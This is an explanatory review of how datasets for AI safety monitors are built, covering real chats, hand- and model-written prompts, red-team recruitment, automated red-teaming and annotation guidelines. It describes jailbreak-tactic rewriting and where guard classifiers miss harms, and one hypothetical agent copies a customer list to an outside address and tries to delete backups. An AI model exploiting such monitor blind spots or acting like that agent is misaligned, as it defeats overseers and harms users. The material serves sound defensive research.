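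Existing detectors did badly. OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7 per cent of the toxic messages and Perspective caught 2.7 per cent, at the thresholds their makers recommended. HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, caught 77.3 per cent but raised about 15 false alarms for every correct flag.

Those detectors differ in design and policy as well as in training data. To isolate the effect of training data, Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model on each of six older datasets, on all six combined, and on half of ToxicChat. They tested every version on the other half. The table gives the main results.

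| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| ToxiGen | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 80.0 |
| RealToxicPrompts | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| ConvAbuse | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 32.3 |
| All six older datasets | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

Combining the older datasets did not make up for where their text came from. ConvAbuse, the best of them, is also the closest match to ToxicChat because it contains abuse aimed at conversational AI systems. The model trained on ToxiGen had high recall on jailbreaks, but this means little because four in five of its flags were wrong.

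Part of ToxicChat's advantage comes from shared annotators and definitions. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset comes from one demonstration site, is over 99 per cent English, and contains only the first message of each conversation, so it cannot include harms that develop over several turns. It also has few examples of rare harms, since one that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about once.

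Later work confirmed that even a small amount of real chat helps. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes WildGuardMix, whose training set has 86,759 items, of which only 1,888 are prompts from real conversations. Leaving these out lowered the guard's F1 on ToxicChat by 10.3 points. On the dataset's own test of model-written prompts, F1 fell only from 88.9 to 88.7, so a builder who relied on that test would have concluded that the real prompts were nearly useless. Even with the real prompts, the guard scored 70.8 on ToxicChat, well below its average of 86.1 across five public prompt benchmarks.

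Real conversations have no labels, and the way builders add them can bring back old blind spots. Rao and colleagues labelled prompts with OpenAI's moderation service, then chose 944 harmful and 944 harmless ones. If the service performed as it had on ToxicChat, about 6 per cent of the messages it passed would be toxic, or some 60 of the 944 prompts labelled harmless. The guard would then have learned to pass some of the harms the service misses. Lin and colleagues also used an automatic filter, accepting messages with very low Perspective scores as non-toxic without reading them, but they first checked it on a hand-labelled trial set, where it missed only 1 of 48 toxic messages.

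### Prompts written by hand

Builders who write prompts by hand control what a dataset contains, and can produce fifty examples of a harm that might otherwise take millions of real conversations to find. Röttger and colleagues count 70 hand-written datasets among the 144 in their review, most of them written by the researchers who published them. These datasets tend to be small and narrow, and the smallest in the review has 40 prompts.

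Hand-written prompts depend on how their writers imagine a harmful user. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets. Some write prompts from scratch, some adapt older datasets, and some start from people's interactions with models. The researchers conclude that the way these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user is. They also argue that practitioners usually picture the threat as a malicious person trying to break the system. Hand-written prompts are therefore a good source of direct requests for help with recognised crimes, but a poor source of harms that involve no attacker, such as a reply that reinforces a stereotype or bad advice to a user who trusts the chatbot.

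The prompts also reflect their writers' habits. If a few people write all the harmful examples, a monitor can learn their phrasing, much as the Waseem classifier could learn the style of three accounts. Templates make this problem worse. Röttger and colleagues found templates in 26 datasets, including HolisticBias, which combines 26 sentence patterns with about 600 descriptions of people to make 459,800 test cases. The number of cases is a poor measure of their variety, because every case follows one of the 26 patterns.

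Prompts by many writers can still add something that model-written ones lack. Rao and colleagues trained their guard partly on 9,491 prompts from older human-written datasets, many of them written by recruited red-teamers. Without these prompts, the guard's average F1 on public tests of harmful replies fell from 82.4 to 76.4. The prompts had no replies with them, so training on prompts alone evidently helped the guard judge replies too.

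### Prompts written by a language model

Language models now write much of this material. Röttger and colleagues' review includes 102 datasets from 2023 and 2024, and 21 of these consist entirely of model-written prompts or questions. A model can write examples for any category on the builder's list, including the rare ones.

In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) used this to correct a weakness of BeaverTails, which has some of the same authors. They say BeaverTails took all its prompts from the internet, which may have left some categories with few examples. Language models wrote at least 77 per cent of the 44,600 prompts in the new dataset. The team wrote guidelines and sample prompts for each of 19 harm categories, then had a model generate prompts for each one separately, at three levels of severity. The model also lengthened short prompts by adding context. By the team's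 analysis, the new prompts cover a wider range of meanings than those in BeaverTails and vary more in length.

This method covers only the categories that the builder names, so gaps in the taxonomy become gaps in the data. Rao and colleagues generated harmful prompts for WildGuardMix under four headings: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. In *Aegis2.0*, the successor to AEGIS, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) used automatic topic analysis to compare WildGuardMix with their own data. They found that WildGuardMix had little on suicide and self-harm or on the sexual abuse of children. Neither subject fits easily under the four headings, which may explain the gap.

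Within a category, a model asked simply for harmful prompts tends to write obvious ones. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of queries on medical advice and self-harm. A language model wrote the first set from a general instruction, and people wrote the second. The third came from the team's own method, in which a model divides the subject into three levels of detail, searches for documents about real cases, notes the countries and social groups involved, and writes queries from these details. The researchers sent all the queries to four chatbots, and another model rated the replies. The table shows the results averaged across the chatbots.

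| Queries | Medical replies with no warning | Self-harm replies rated harmful or risky |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, general instruction | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Human-written | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Model-written from real cases | 29.8% | 16.5% |

Rashid and colleagues read the queries and found the first set less nuanced and less implicit than the other two. If a monitor's training data consisted of such prompts, it would include many users who state what they want and few who only hint at it. A model also wrote the third set, so model-written queries can be more nuanced and implicit than those in the first.

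The same study offers weaker evidence about monitors. One guard model passed 13.7 per cent of the human-written self-harm queries as safe but 56.4 per cent of those based on real cases. The researchers suspect that guards detect explicit content but miss harm that depends on context. However, their reviewers checked that the queries were about self-harm, not that each one was harmful. Some are written from the perspective of researchers or healthcare workers, and a guard may be right to pass those.

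Prompts written by a model can also carry its phrasing. *Aegis2.0* reports that GPT-4 generated 85 per cent of the WildGuardMix training set, and Rao and colleagues concede that synthetic data may not match what people really type. Builders can spread the writing across more models, and *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, used 74. Rao and colleagues instead extracted jailbreak tactics from real users' conversations and had a model rewrite plain prompts with two to seven tactics each. Removing these rewritten prompts from training lowered F1 on the disguised prompts in their test from 85.5 to 77.1. But they used OpenAI's moderation service to find those conversations, so their prompts probably lack tactics that the service did not flag.

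### Choosing the harmless examples

A monitor learns to tell harmful examples from harmless ones, so both sets matter equally. Harmless examples are easiest to collect from ordinary chat, where people ask about recipes, homework and code. But examples collected this way differ from the harmful ones in subject as well as in harm, and the difference in subject is easier to learn.

The invented dataset has 250 harmful exchanges on self-harm. Suppose they all mention the subject openly, and that the 5,000 harmless exchanges come from ordinary chat and only 10 of them do. A monitor that flags every mention would flag 260 exchanges, of which 250 (96 per cent) are harmful. It would catch all the self-harm in the test and add only 0.2 percentage points to the false positive rate. The test would not show that, in use, the monitor would flag a nurse who asks about warning signs and miss a user who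 hints at suicide without naming it.

If the builder replaces 250 of the ordinary exchanges with harmless ones about self-harm, such as questions from worried parents, nurses and novelists, the same rule is right in only 250 of 510 cases, or 49 per cent. The subject no longer predicts the label, so the monitor can lower its loss only by learning what separates a dangerous exchange from a harmless one on the same subject.

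Rao and colleagues included two kinds of matched harmless prompt in WildGuardMix. One kind looks like a harmful request, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and the other deals with a sensitive subject safely. They also rewrote harmless prompts with the same jailbreak tactics as the harmful ones, so that the tactics alone would not be enough to identify a harmful request. *SingGuard-NSFA* matches its examples even more closely by having generator models write them in pairs, one risky and one harmless, that are meant to share surface features.

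Even when harmful and harmless prompts cover the same subjects, a monitor can learn to tell them apart by style if they come from different sources. If GPT-4 wrote the harmful prompts and real users typed the harmless ones, the monitor could learn to separate polished prose from hurried typing. The builder can check for this by counting the harmful and harmless examples from each source. In WildGuardMix, the prompts from real conversations are evenly split, but 78 per cent of those from older human-written datasets are harmless. A monitor trained on WildGuardMix could therefore learn to treat the style of the older datasets as a sign that a prompt is harmless.

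### Producing the replies

A monitor that judges replies needs both harmful and harmless answers to harmful prompts. Chatbots with safety training usually refuse such prompts, so builders get harmful replies from models with little or no safety training. Ghosh and colleagues used Mistral-7B-v0.1, which complied with many harmful requests. Rao and colleagues sent each prompt to several models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then labelled the replies, and the team reclassified those that did not match the instruction.

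These methods tie the label to the form of the reply. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) measured the result in *When Refusal Looks Safe*. They counted the replies to harmful prompts by type and label in WildGuardMix and in GR-Train, the training data for the GuardReasoner family of guards.

| Reply to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
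| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labelled "harmless", as are all but 114 of the 19,750 in GR-Train. This is partly because the WildGuard instructions define some mixed replies as compliance, and partly because most refusals are harmless. But the pattern also lets a monitor score well with a shortcut. A monitor that labelled every refusal harmless and every other reply harmful, whatever their content, would match 89 per cent of the labels in WildGuardMix and 93 per cent in GR-Train.

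Guards trained on these two datasets were more likely than the others in the study to let signs of refusal outweigh harmful content. The weakness was much smaller in two guards trained on Aegis2.0 or on data derived from it. Ghosh and colleagues had noticed that Mistral's replies included too few refusals, so they added 5,200 harmless replies from another model, Gemma-2-27B, which make up 30 per cent of the prompt-and-reply pairs in the dataset. They told Gemma to vary its approach, so some replies refuse outright, while others offer a different kind of help, explain the possible consequences, teach something relevant or steer the conversation to a safer subject.

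The added replies may explain the difference, since they give a guard many kinds of harmless answer to learn from instead of one standard refusal. But the guards also differ in their underlying models and the rest of their training data, so the comparison does not prove this. *PKU-SafeRLHF* instead generated all its replies with models from one family, none of them a safety-trained chat model, and 54 per cent of the resulting pairs were safe. The style of a particular kind of model is therefore less likely to reveal the label, although refusals may still do so.

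Standard tests would not have shown Ghosh and colleagues how useful their added replies were. Without those additions, the guard's F1 on replies rose slightly on WildGuardMix (from 75.7 to 77.1) and on Aegis2.0 itself (from 86.6 to 87.6), but fell on XSTest (from 88.3 to 84.7). The table of reply types and labels is a more direct check. A builder can draw one up before training and look for empty or nearly empty cells, which mark combinations the monitor will have few or no examples of.

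## Recruiting the red team

Many of the human-written prompts in safety datasets come from red-teamers a company recruited to attack its own model. Red-teamers test only for harms that occur to them, so the choice of recruits affects which harms reach the dataset, as do their instructions, pay and available time.

A larger team is not necessarily a broader one. Suppose that one in 100 of the people a company might recruit would think of testing for a particular harm. If the company picks n of them at random, the chance that at least one thinks of it is

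$$P = 1 - 0.99^n$$

which is about 40 per cent for 50 recruits and 96 per cent for 324. But if noticing the harm takes a language or a profession that none of these people know, the chance is zero however many the company recruits.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes a team of 324 US-based crowdworkers, people paid to do short online tasks. They attacked Anthropic's language models between November 2021 and June 2022, and Anthropic published the resulting 38,961 conversations. The models are long out of date, but dataset builders have kept using the prompts.

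Only 115 of the workers completed a survey about themselves. Of these, 94 were white, ten were Black, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. None was under 25, and two were 65 or older. About two-thirds had a college degree, compared with a third of the US population. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether people from different groups tested for different harms.

The instructions asked workers to talk to an AI assistant and "to get it to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Workers received a few example topics but could choose their own, and Anthropic encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material. This protects workers but may keep some of the most distressing subjects out of the data. After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so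 the data reflects the workers' own ideas of harm.

Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, or one conversation every six minutes or less. Paying by the set rewards speed, and some workers reused one sentence over and over, changing only a couple of words.

About 50 people produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. That is about 620 conversations each, compared with about 28 each for everyone else. The effective number of contributors is one way to measure such concentration:

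$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Here s_i is person i's share of the attacks. If everyone contributes equally, the result is the number of people. For Anthropic's team, the result is at most about 77. An auditor can calculate the exact value because the published data includes an anonymous identifier for each worker.

To find out which harms the attacks covered, reviewers tagged each of 1,000 attacks with up to two of 20 topics. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour (such as lying and cheating) and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse were among the less common. Reviewers also chose "other" often, so the 20 topics did not cover everything the workers tried.

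Some harms are missing from the published data altogether. The researchers saw no requests for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python. Anthropic's own staff also found successful kinds of attack that the published data does not include.

The workers rated about 35 per cent of their attacks as successful. Three reviewers rated the same 1,000 conversations on the workers' five-point scale, and agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was low, with a kappa of 0.32. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. If a builder keeps only successful attacks, the dataset therefore depends a good deal on who judges success.

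### How far the prompts travelled

The papers on four widely used datasets show how much each one owes to Anthropic's crowdworkers.

| Dataset | What it took from Anthropic | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard's data | The first message of each conversation, citing the 2022 study | Inan and colleagues |
| BeaverTails | Opening questions from the red-team attacks and one other source, over 28,000 before selection | *BeaverTails* |
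| Aegis | Prompts from a related collection about harmlessness, not from the red-team attacks themselves | *AEGIS* |
| WildGuardMix | 243 prompts from the red-team attacks and 9,248 from related collections | Rao and colleagues |

The 243 prompts that WildGuardMix took from the red-team attacks are about 0.3 per cent of its training items, and 6,000 of the other 9,248 are harmless requests from a collection about helpfulness. But Rao and colleagues also tested their guard on BeaverTails, Aegis and a third dataset that shares its prompts with BeaverTails. Good scores on all three are weaker evidence than good scores on three unrelated tests, even if no test item appears in the training data.

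Llama Guard and BeaverTails discarded everything after the first message, including any harm that emerged later in the conversation. BeaverTails also drew on the 2022 study for its harm categories. It has 333,963 labelled rows but only 16,851 different prompts, so its size is a poor measure of how many ideas the red-teamers had.

Self-harm, one of the rarer topics in the 2022 sample, is also rare in the datasets that followed. It accounts for 0.6 per cent of the prompts in Llama Guard's data, and about 0.7 per cent of both the labels in Aegis and the rows in BeaverTails. The shared source is only one possible explanation, because the three datasets define and count self-harm differently and people who invent attacks may seldom choose it. Combining the three would give a builder more examples of self-harm without making it a larger share of the data.

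### Assigning red-teamers to targets

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a red-teaming exercise that gave people much less choice. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations in English with a proprietary language model. A program generated the instructions for each conversation. The instructions specified which rule from a safety policy the red-teamer should get the model to break, how aggressive to be, and a use to imitate, such as searching for information. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, they also specified a target group defined by gender, race or both. Red-teamers chose the topic themselves. The researchers paid them for their time so that they had no reason to rush.

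The attacks covered most of the target groups evenly. The exceptions were non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the researchers could not recruit enough members of these groups to judge the conversations.

Because coverage was even, the exercise also showed that the model was more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about some combinations of race and gender, although it was not significantly more likely to do so about any one race or gender. It stereotyped women of colour more than white men. An open-ended exercise might have produced too few conversations about each combination to reveal this.

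To compare coverage, Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources: STAR, Anthropic's 2022 data, a red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and real conversations that users had flagged for bad model behavior. A program grouped the conversations by similarity into 20 clusters, which reviewers then named. The table shows what share of each source fell into eight of the clusters.

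| Cluster | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 25.5% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Racism | 16.2% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Medicine and wellness | 14.2% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Help with malicious acts | 1.0% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Crime and malicious use | 3.2% | 15.0% | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.3% | 0.2% | 12.3% | 2.6% |
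| Advice and recommendations | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 13.5% |

STAR's largest clusters match its instructions, so assigning targets does steer red-teamers. The comparison does not show that STAR covered a wider range of harms, since its three largest clusters contain 56 per cent of its conversations, compared with 52 per cent for Anthropic's and 43 per cent for DEF CON's. The three exercises also used different models in different years, so the instructions may not explain all the differences.

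The last column may worry builders more. Two clusters, covering advice, images and software, make up nearly 44 per cent of the conversations that users flagged but at most 1.3 per cent of any red team's conversations. Part of this gap may have little to do with harm, since users also flag unhelpful answers and can upload files, which STAR's red-teamers could not do. But bad advice can hurt a user who trusts it, and the red teams produced few conversations of that kind.

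The researchers also tested whether people are better at attacking a model on subjects that concern their own group. Members of the target group made half the attacks and other people made the other half, and their success rates did not differ significantly. The two groups may still have found different kinds of harm, which success rates don't measure.

Group membership had a clearer effect on judgments. Annotators from the target group said that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for other annotators. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, a difference that could be chance. A red-teaming exercise on hate speech therefore needs members of the target groups among its reviewers, even if other people write the attacks.

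### Dataset makers with similar backgrounds

Researchers who make their own red-teaming datasets often have similar backgrounds. All 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had a background in computing, and 15 were doctoral students. None had worked with experts from outside computing on red-teaming, although one said that judging instructions for poison gas would require a professional. Only three came from industry, so the interviews are weak evidence of how companies staff their own red teams.

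Ten of the 22 people had reused existing datasets, and in doing so they often adopted someone else's definition of harm. One took harmful questions from BeaverTails along with its 14 categories, and found that many of the questions described the same act in different words. That person's list of harms therefore comes partly from the 2022 study.

Some people who reused data selected which prompts to include. One removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because the labels did not match his understanding of the law. Another chose mostly requests about illegal activity, which he considered more serious than fake news about celebrities. In each case, one person's judgment removed or reduced the data's coverage of a harm.

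Starting from scratch has the same weakness. A team building a dataset about social stigmas read papers and asked people for examples, then kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. This filter dropped any stigmas that people elsewhere would recognise but these judges did not.

### Pressure inside companies

A company can recruit capable people and still stop them from finding or reporting harms. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with red-teamers. Most said red-teaming happens after developers have built the product, when fixing a serious flaw would delay the launch. One recalled a manager hinting, on the fifth day of testing, that the red team should let the defending team win. Another team found a serious weakness in a weather system, and its managers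 ordered it to stop the attacks.

Instructions can be just as restrictive. One expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to test whether a government chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. Such an exercise would mostly find harmful text that contains the listed words. A monitor trained on the results could then learn to use those words as a shortcut for identifying harm.

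Few of the teams consulted users. When Ren and colleagues asked red-teamers whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers that ranged from teenagers to customers of the company's shopping site. Junior staff often did the red-teaming. One red team had four part-time interns, and in another project six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. At one company, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography to women after several men found it distressing, so women judged nearly all the content in that category.

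These accounts come from a small group of people in one country, whom the researchers found partly through referrals within the group. The accounts explain how a company can miss harms or suppress findings, but they do not measure how often this happens.

### Lay people, experts and affected groups

Lay red-teamers are an inexpensive source of varied attacks. Anthropic put the cost of its crowdworkers at $60,000 or more, about $1.50 per conversation. Lay people are less suited to harms that take specialist knowledge to recognise. Anthropic's workers asked for instructions for bombs and drugs, but Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether the workers could tell a dangerous answer from nonsense. The researchers also suggest that experts might have tried attacks involving code, which were missing from the crowdworkers' attempts. They note that experts who tested DALL-E 2 reported problems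 with copyright and trademarks, which the crowdworkers did not find. But DALL-E 2 generates images, so expertise alone does not explain the difference.

Experts may know a harm well without knowing how people use a chatbot. Ren and colleagues report that psychologists helped one company with a therapy chatbot, but that users found standard psychological questionnaires confusing or irritating when an AI system administered them. Knowledge of the system can also narrow the search for flaws. One red-teamer said that colleagues who knew how developers had trained a model tended to look in predictable places. Detailed instructions may also suit experts less well, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest offering these only as a starting point.

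People from different cultures may notice different failures in the same model. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed one person who had asked a model, in English and in Chinese, whether prolonged phone use would affect their eyesight. The English reply sarcastically warned of blindness, while the Chinese one dismissed the worry and told the user to carry on. A tester who reads only one of the languages would miss one of these failures. Another interviewee did not know whether to count prompts about cannabis as harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

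Translating prompts does not replace cultural knowledge. An interviewee who worked on Korean chatbots noted that a reply can sound natural in English but strange in Korean. These individual examples do not show how many more harms a multicultural team would find, but they are consistent with Tasawong and colleagues' finding that leading guards let through a prompt with a false assumption about Indonesians.

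Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining open-ended attacks with attacks on a set list of harms. A builder could assign most red-teamers to particular harms, find reviewers who understand each one, and leave the rest free to try anything. The builder should record how many times red-teamers tried to elicit each harm and how often they succeeded. Otherwise a harm that the model resisted looks the same in the data as a harm that nobody tested.

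### Automated red-teaming

Language models can also attack other models. An attacking model writes prompts, the target model replies, and a classifier scores the replies for harm. The system keeps the prompts that got high scores and uses them to guide the next round. Each attempt costs little, and the attacks can target any harm a builder names, but the system discards a prompt if the classifier fails to detect the harm in the reply.

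The invented dataset shows how quickly this can distort the results. Suppose an automated attacker obtains 1,000 harmful replies for each of the four harms, and the monitor described there scores them. It flags 950 replies on hate and harassment, 900 on violence, 600 on self-harm and 200 on fraud. Fraud's share of the harmful replies falls from 25 per cent to 7.5 per cent of those the system keeps. If the next round has the same proportions as the replies it kept, fraud falls to 1.9 per cent. After t rounds, harm k's share is

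$$s_k(t) = \frac{s_k(0)\, r_k^{\,t}}{\sum_j s_j(0)\, r_j^{\,t}}$$

where s_k(0) is its share before any scoring and r_k is the classifier's recall on it. The calculation assumes that recall stays the same from round to round. A builder who then tests the same monitor on the kept replies will measure a recall of 100 per cent, because the set contains only replies that the monitor flagged.

Two of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had filtered data in a similar way. One used OpenAI's moderation service to find adversarial prompts in existing conversations and kept those whose replies Llama Guard labelled harmful. The other used a classifier from an earlier project on attacks against chatbots, and acknowledged inheriting that project's definition of toxicity. Because Llama Guard was trained on Anthropic's prompts, the 2022 crowdworkers may have influenced the first person's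 dataset even if it contains none of their prompts.

Automated red-teaming is still useful despite this objection. A classifier that recognises insults can reveal that a model produces insults about a group nobody had thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues cite earlier automated work that found groups a chatbot discussed offensively, as well as leaks of personal information and private training data. Developers can confirm some of these harms without a classifier. For example, they can check for leaked training data by searching the training data for the same text.

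Large exercises also leave little alternative to automatic scoring. One interviewee had run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. But 11 of the 15 red-teamers whom Ren and colleagues count did not rely on current tools, though they had high hopes for automation. One of their interviewees wanted experts from different fields to write the first examples, so that automated tools would have something to build on in areas with no existing data.

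Using several classifiers helps if they miss different things. If three classifiers each catch 20 per cent of fraud and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 49 per cent, but only 20 per cent if they learned from the same data and miss the same cases. A builder who wants to test a monitor should therefore score the attacks with classifiers trained on different data from the monitor's.

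The builder should also have people read a random sample of the replies that the classifier passed as harmless. If they find no harmful replies among 300, the builder can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the passed replies are harmful. This works only if the readers can recognise the harms, so even an automated exercise depends on whom the builder recruits.

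## Writing the annotation guideline

An annotation guideline gives annotators written instructions for what to label as harmful. It determines how the categories in a taxonomy apply to particular texts, so two benchmark builders with the same categories and texts can produce different labels if their guidelines differ. Outsiders often cannot check how the categories were applied. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren, et al., 2026) points out that BeaverTails and WildGuardMix come without detailed annotation guidelines.

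### One message under two guidelines

Suppose a user writes, "How many of my gran's sleeping tablets would be dangerous? She leaves them lying around." Two benchmark builders both include self-harm and violence in their lists of harms, and their annotators label the message under these invented guidelines.

| | Guideline A | Guideline B |
|---|---|---|
| What to judge | The user's message | The full answer that the user is asking for |
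| Label it harmful if | The text shows that the user wants to hurt someone | The answer could help someone cause a serious injury |
| If unsure | Label it harmless | Label it harmful |

An annotator using guideline A looks for a wish to hurt someone and finds none, since the second sentence suggests worry about an accident. The label is "harmless", and the last rule requires that label even if some doubt remains. An annotator using guideline B imagines a full answer, which would state a dangerous dose. Somebody planning a suicide or a poisoning could use that number, so the label is "harmful".

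Neither annotator has made a mistake. A monitor trained on the first annotator's labels will tend to pass questions from suicidal users who hide their reasons, and one trained on the second's will tend to flag carers and worried parents. Collecting more labels under the same guideline would not correct either tendency.

### What annotators judge

Some datasets give a prompt and its reply a single label. Oesterling and colleagues warn that annotators may then confuse the two, even when instructed to judge only the reply. Annotators can easily miss dangerous medical advice this way, because the user's question is innocent. Labeling the prompt and the reply separately makes such cases visible.

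Annotators who judge messages one at a time can miss harms that build up over a conversation. Suppose a companion chatbot sends a lonely teenager 30 replies. The early ones sympathise, later ones agree that the teenager's friends do not care and advise against telling a parent, and the last describes death as a relief. An annotator who sees each reply separately may mark only the last as harmful. The other 29 then enter the training set labelled harmless, so the monitor learns to pass the replies that led up to the last one.

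Grooming follows a similar course. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) draw on research describing how adults groom children through praise, small talk, isolation, tests of compliance and sexual desensitisation. Most of these steps involve no harmful words. In *MTMCS-Bench*, Liu, Kim and colleagues found a related gap in tests of models that handle both images and text. Most existing tests of how context affects safety cover a single turn, and they often miss malicious intent that emerges gradually.

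Annotators who give a whole conversation a single label can overlook one harmful reply in a long and otherwise ordinary exchange, and the label does not show when a monitor should intervene. A builder can avoid both problems by having annotators read the conversation in order, label each message, and mark the first turn at which the conversation so far is harmful.

The same choice arises with AI agents. An agent that copies a customer list, compresses the file and sends it to an outside address has taken three ordinary office actions. Annotators who judge each action alone will miss the data theft, which is obvious from the full record. But if they judge only the final outcome, they will miss an agent that tried to delete the backups and failed because it lacked permission.

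### How much context annotators see

The same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such differences change people's safety judgments. They took requests from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, and added descriptions of the situation, including who is asking and why. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's page on *CASE-Bench*, it has 450 requests, each with one context meant to make it safe and one meant to make it unsafe. About 21 annotators judged each of the 900 combinations.

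Context substantially affected the annotators' judgments, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The researchers wrote the contexts to push judgments in opposite directions, so the result shows that context can change a label, but not how often it would do so in ordinary traffic. Seven language models, most of them from 2024, matched the majority of annotators on 78 to 89 per cent of the items. Commercial models in particular often disagreed with people about requests in safe contexts.

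Context can also reveal harm in a reply that looks sensible. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the safety of chatbots' advice on health and money on a scale from 1 to 7. Without information about the user, the advice scored about 5 ("safe"). When the rater also had a profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same advice scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For example, one set of tips for getting in shape for a big event suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could endanger a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. The researchers did not check the model's ratings against human experts' ratings, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

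These findings might suggest that annotators should see as much context as possible. But a monitor cannot use information it never receives. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from a strange adult writing to a 13-year-old or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. Annotators who know the sender will give the same words different labels. Suppose 30 per cent of the copies in a training set have the label "harmful". If the monitor sees only the words and gives them a probability p of being harmful, its average loss on them is

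$$L(p) = -0.3\ln p - 0.7\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at p = 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor will pass every copy, including those from groomers.

Annotators should normally see the same information as the monitor. If they cannot judge a text without knowing the sender's age or the earlier messages, the builder should try to give the monitor that information too. If that isn't possible, the guideline needs a rule for texts whose harmfulness depends on missing facts.

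### What annotators know about the author

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested whether information about a tweet's author changes how people label it. Crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets, some in white-aligned English and others in African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders take as insults are friendly. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, which the researchers estimated from the tweet's words, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for the tweets in African American English.

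| What the workers knew | Could be offensive to anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to rate a tweet as offensive to anyone, but only information about race made them significantly less likely to rate it as offensive to themselves. The wording of the question had a larger effect. Among workers who saw only the tweet, asking about "anyone" instead of "you" raised offensiveness ratings by 15.6 percentage points, while the largest reduction from information about the author was 12.4 points. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that three-quarters of the workers were white and that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

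The labels also affected classifiers. Sap and colleagues trained one on a widely used dataset of tweets and tested it on tweets labelled inoffensive in the same dataset. It marked 46.3 per cent of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in white-aligned English.

Later studies found that annotators' ratings also vary with their beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs. According to Sabadin and colleagues, who summarise the same research, these people tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic and African American English as more toxic. A dataset they labelled would therefore mark less of the abuse aimed at Black users as toxic, and more of what those users write.

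The problem has persisted beyond the older classifiers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training, matched human preferences about 4 per cent less accurately on texts in African American Language than on texts in white mainstream English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that dialect alone can still lead harmful-content detectors to flag texts disproportionately.

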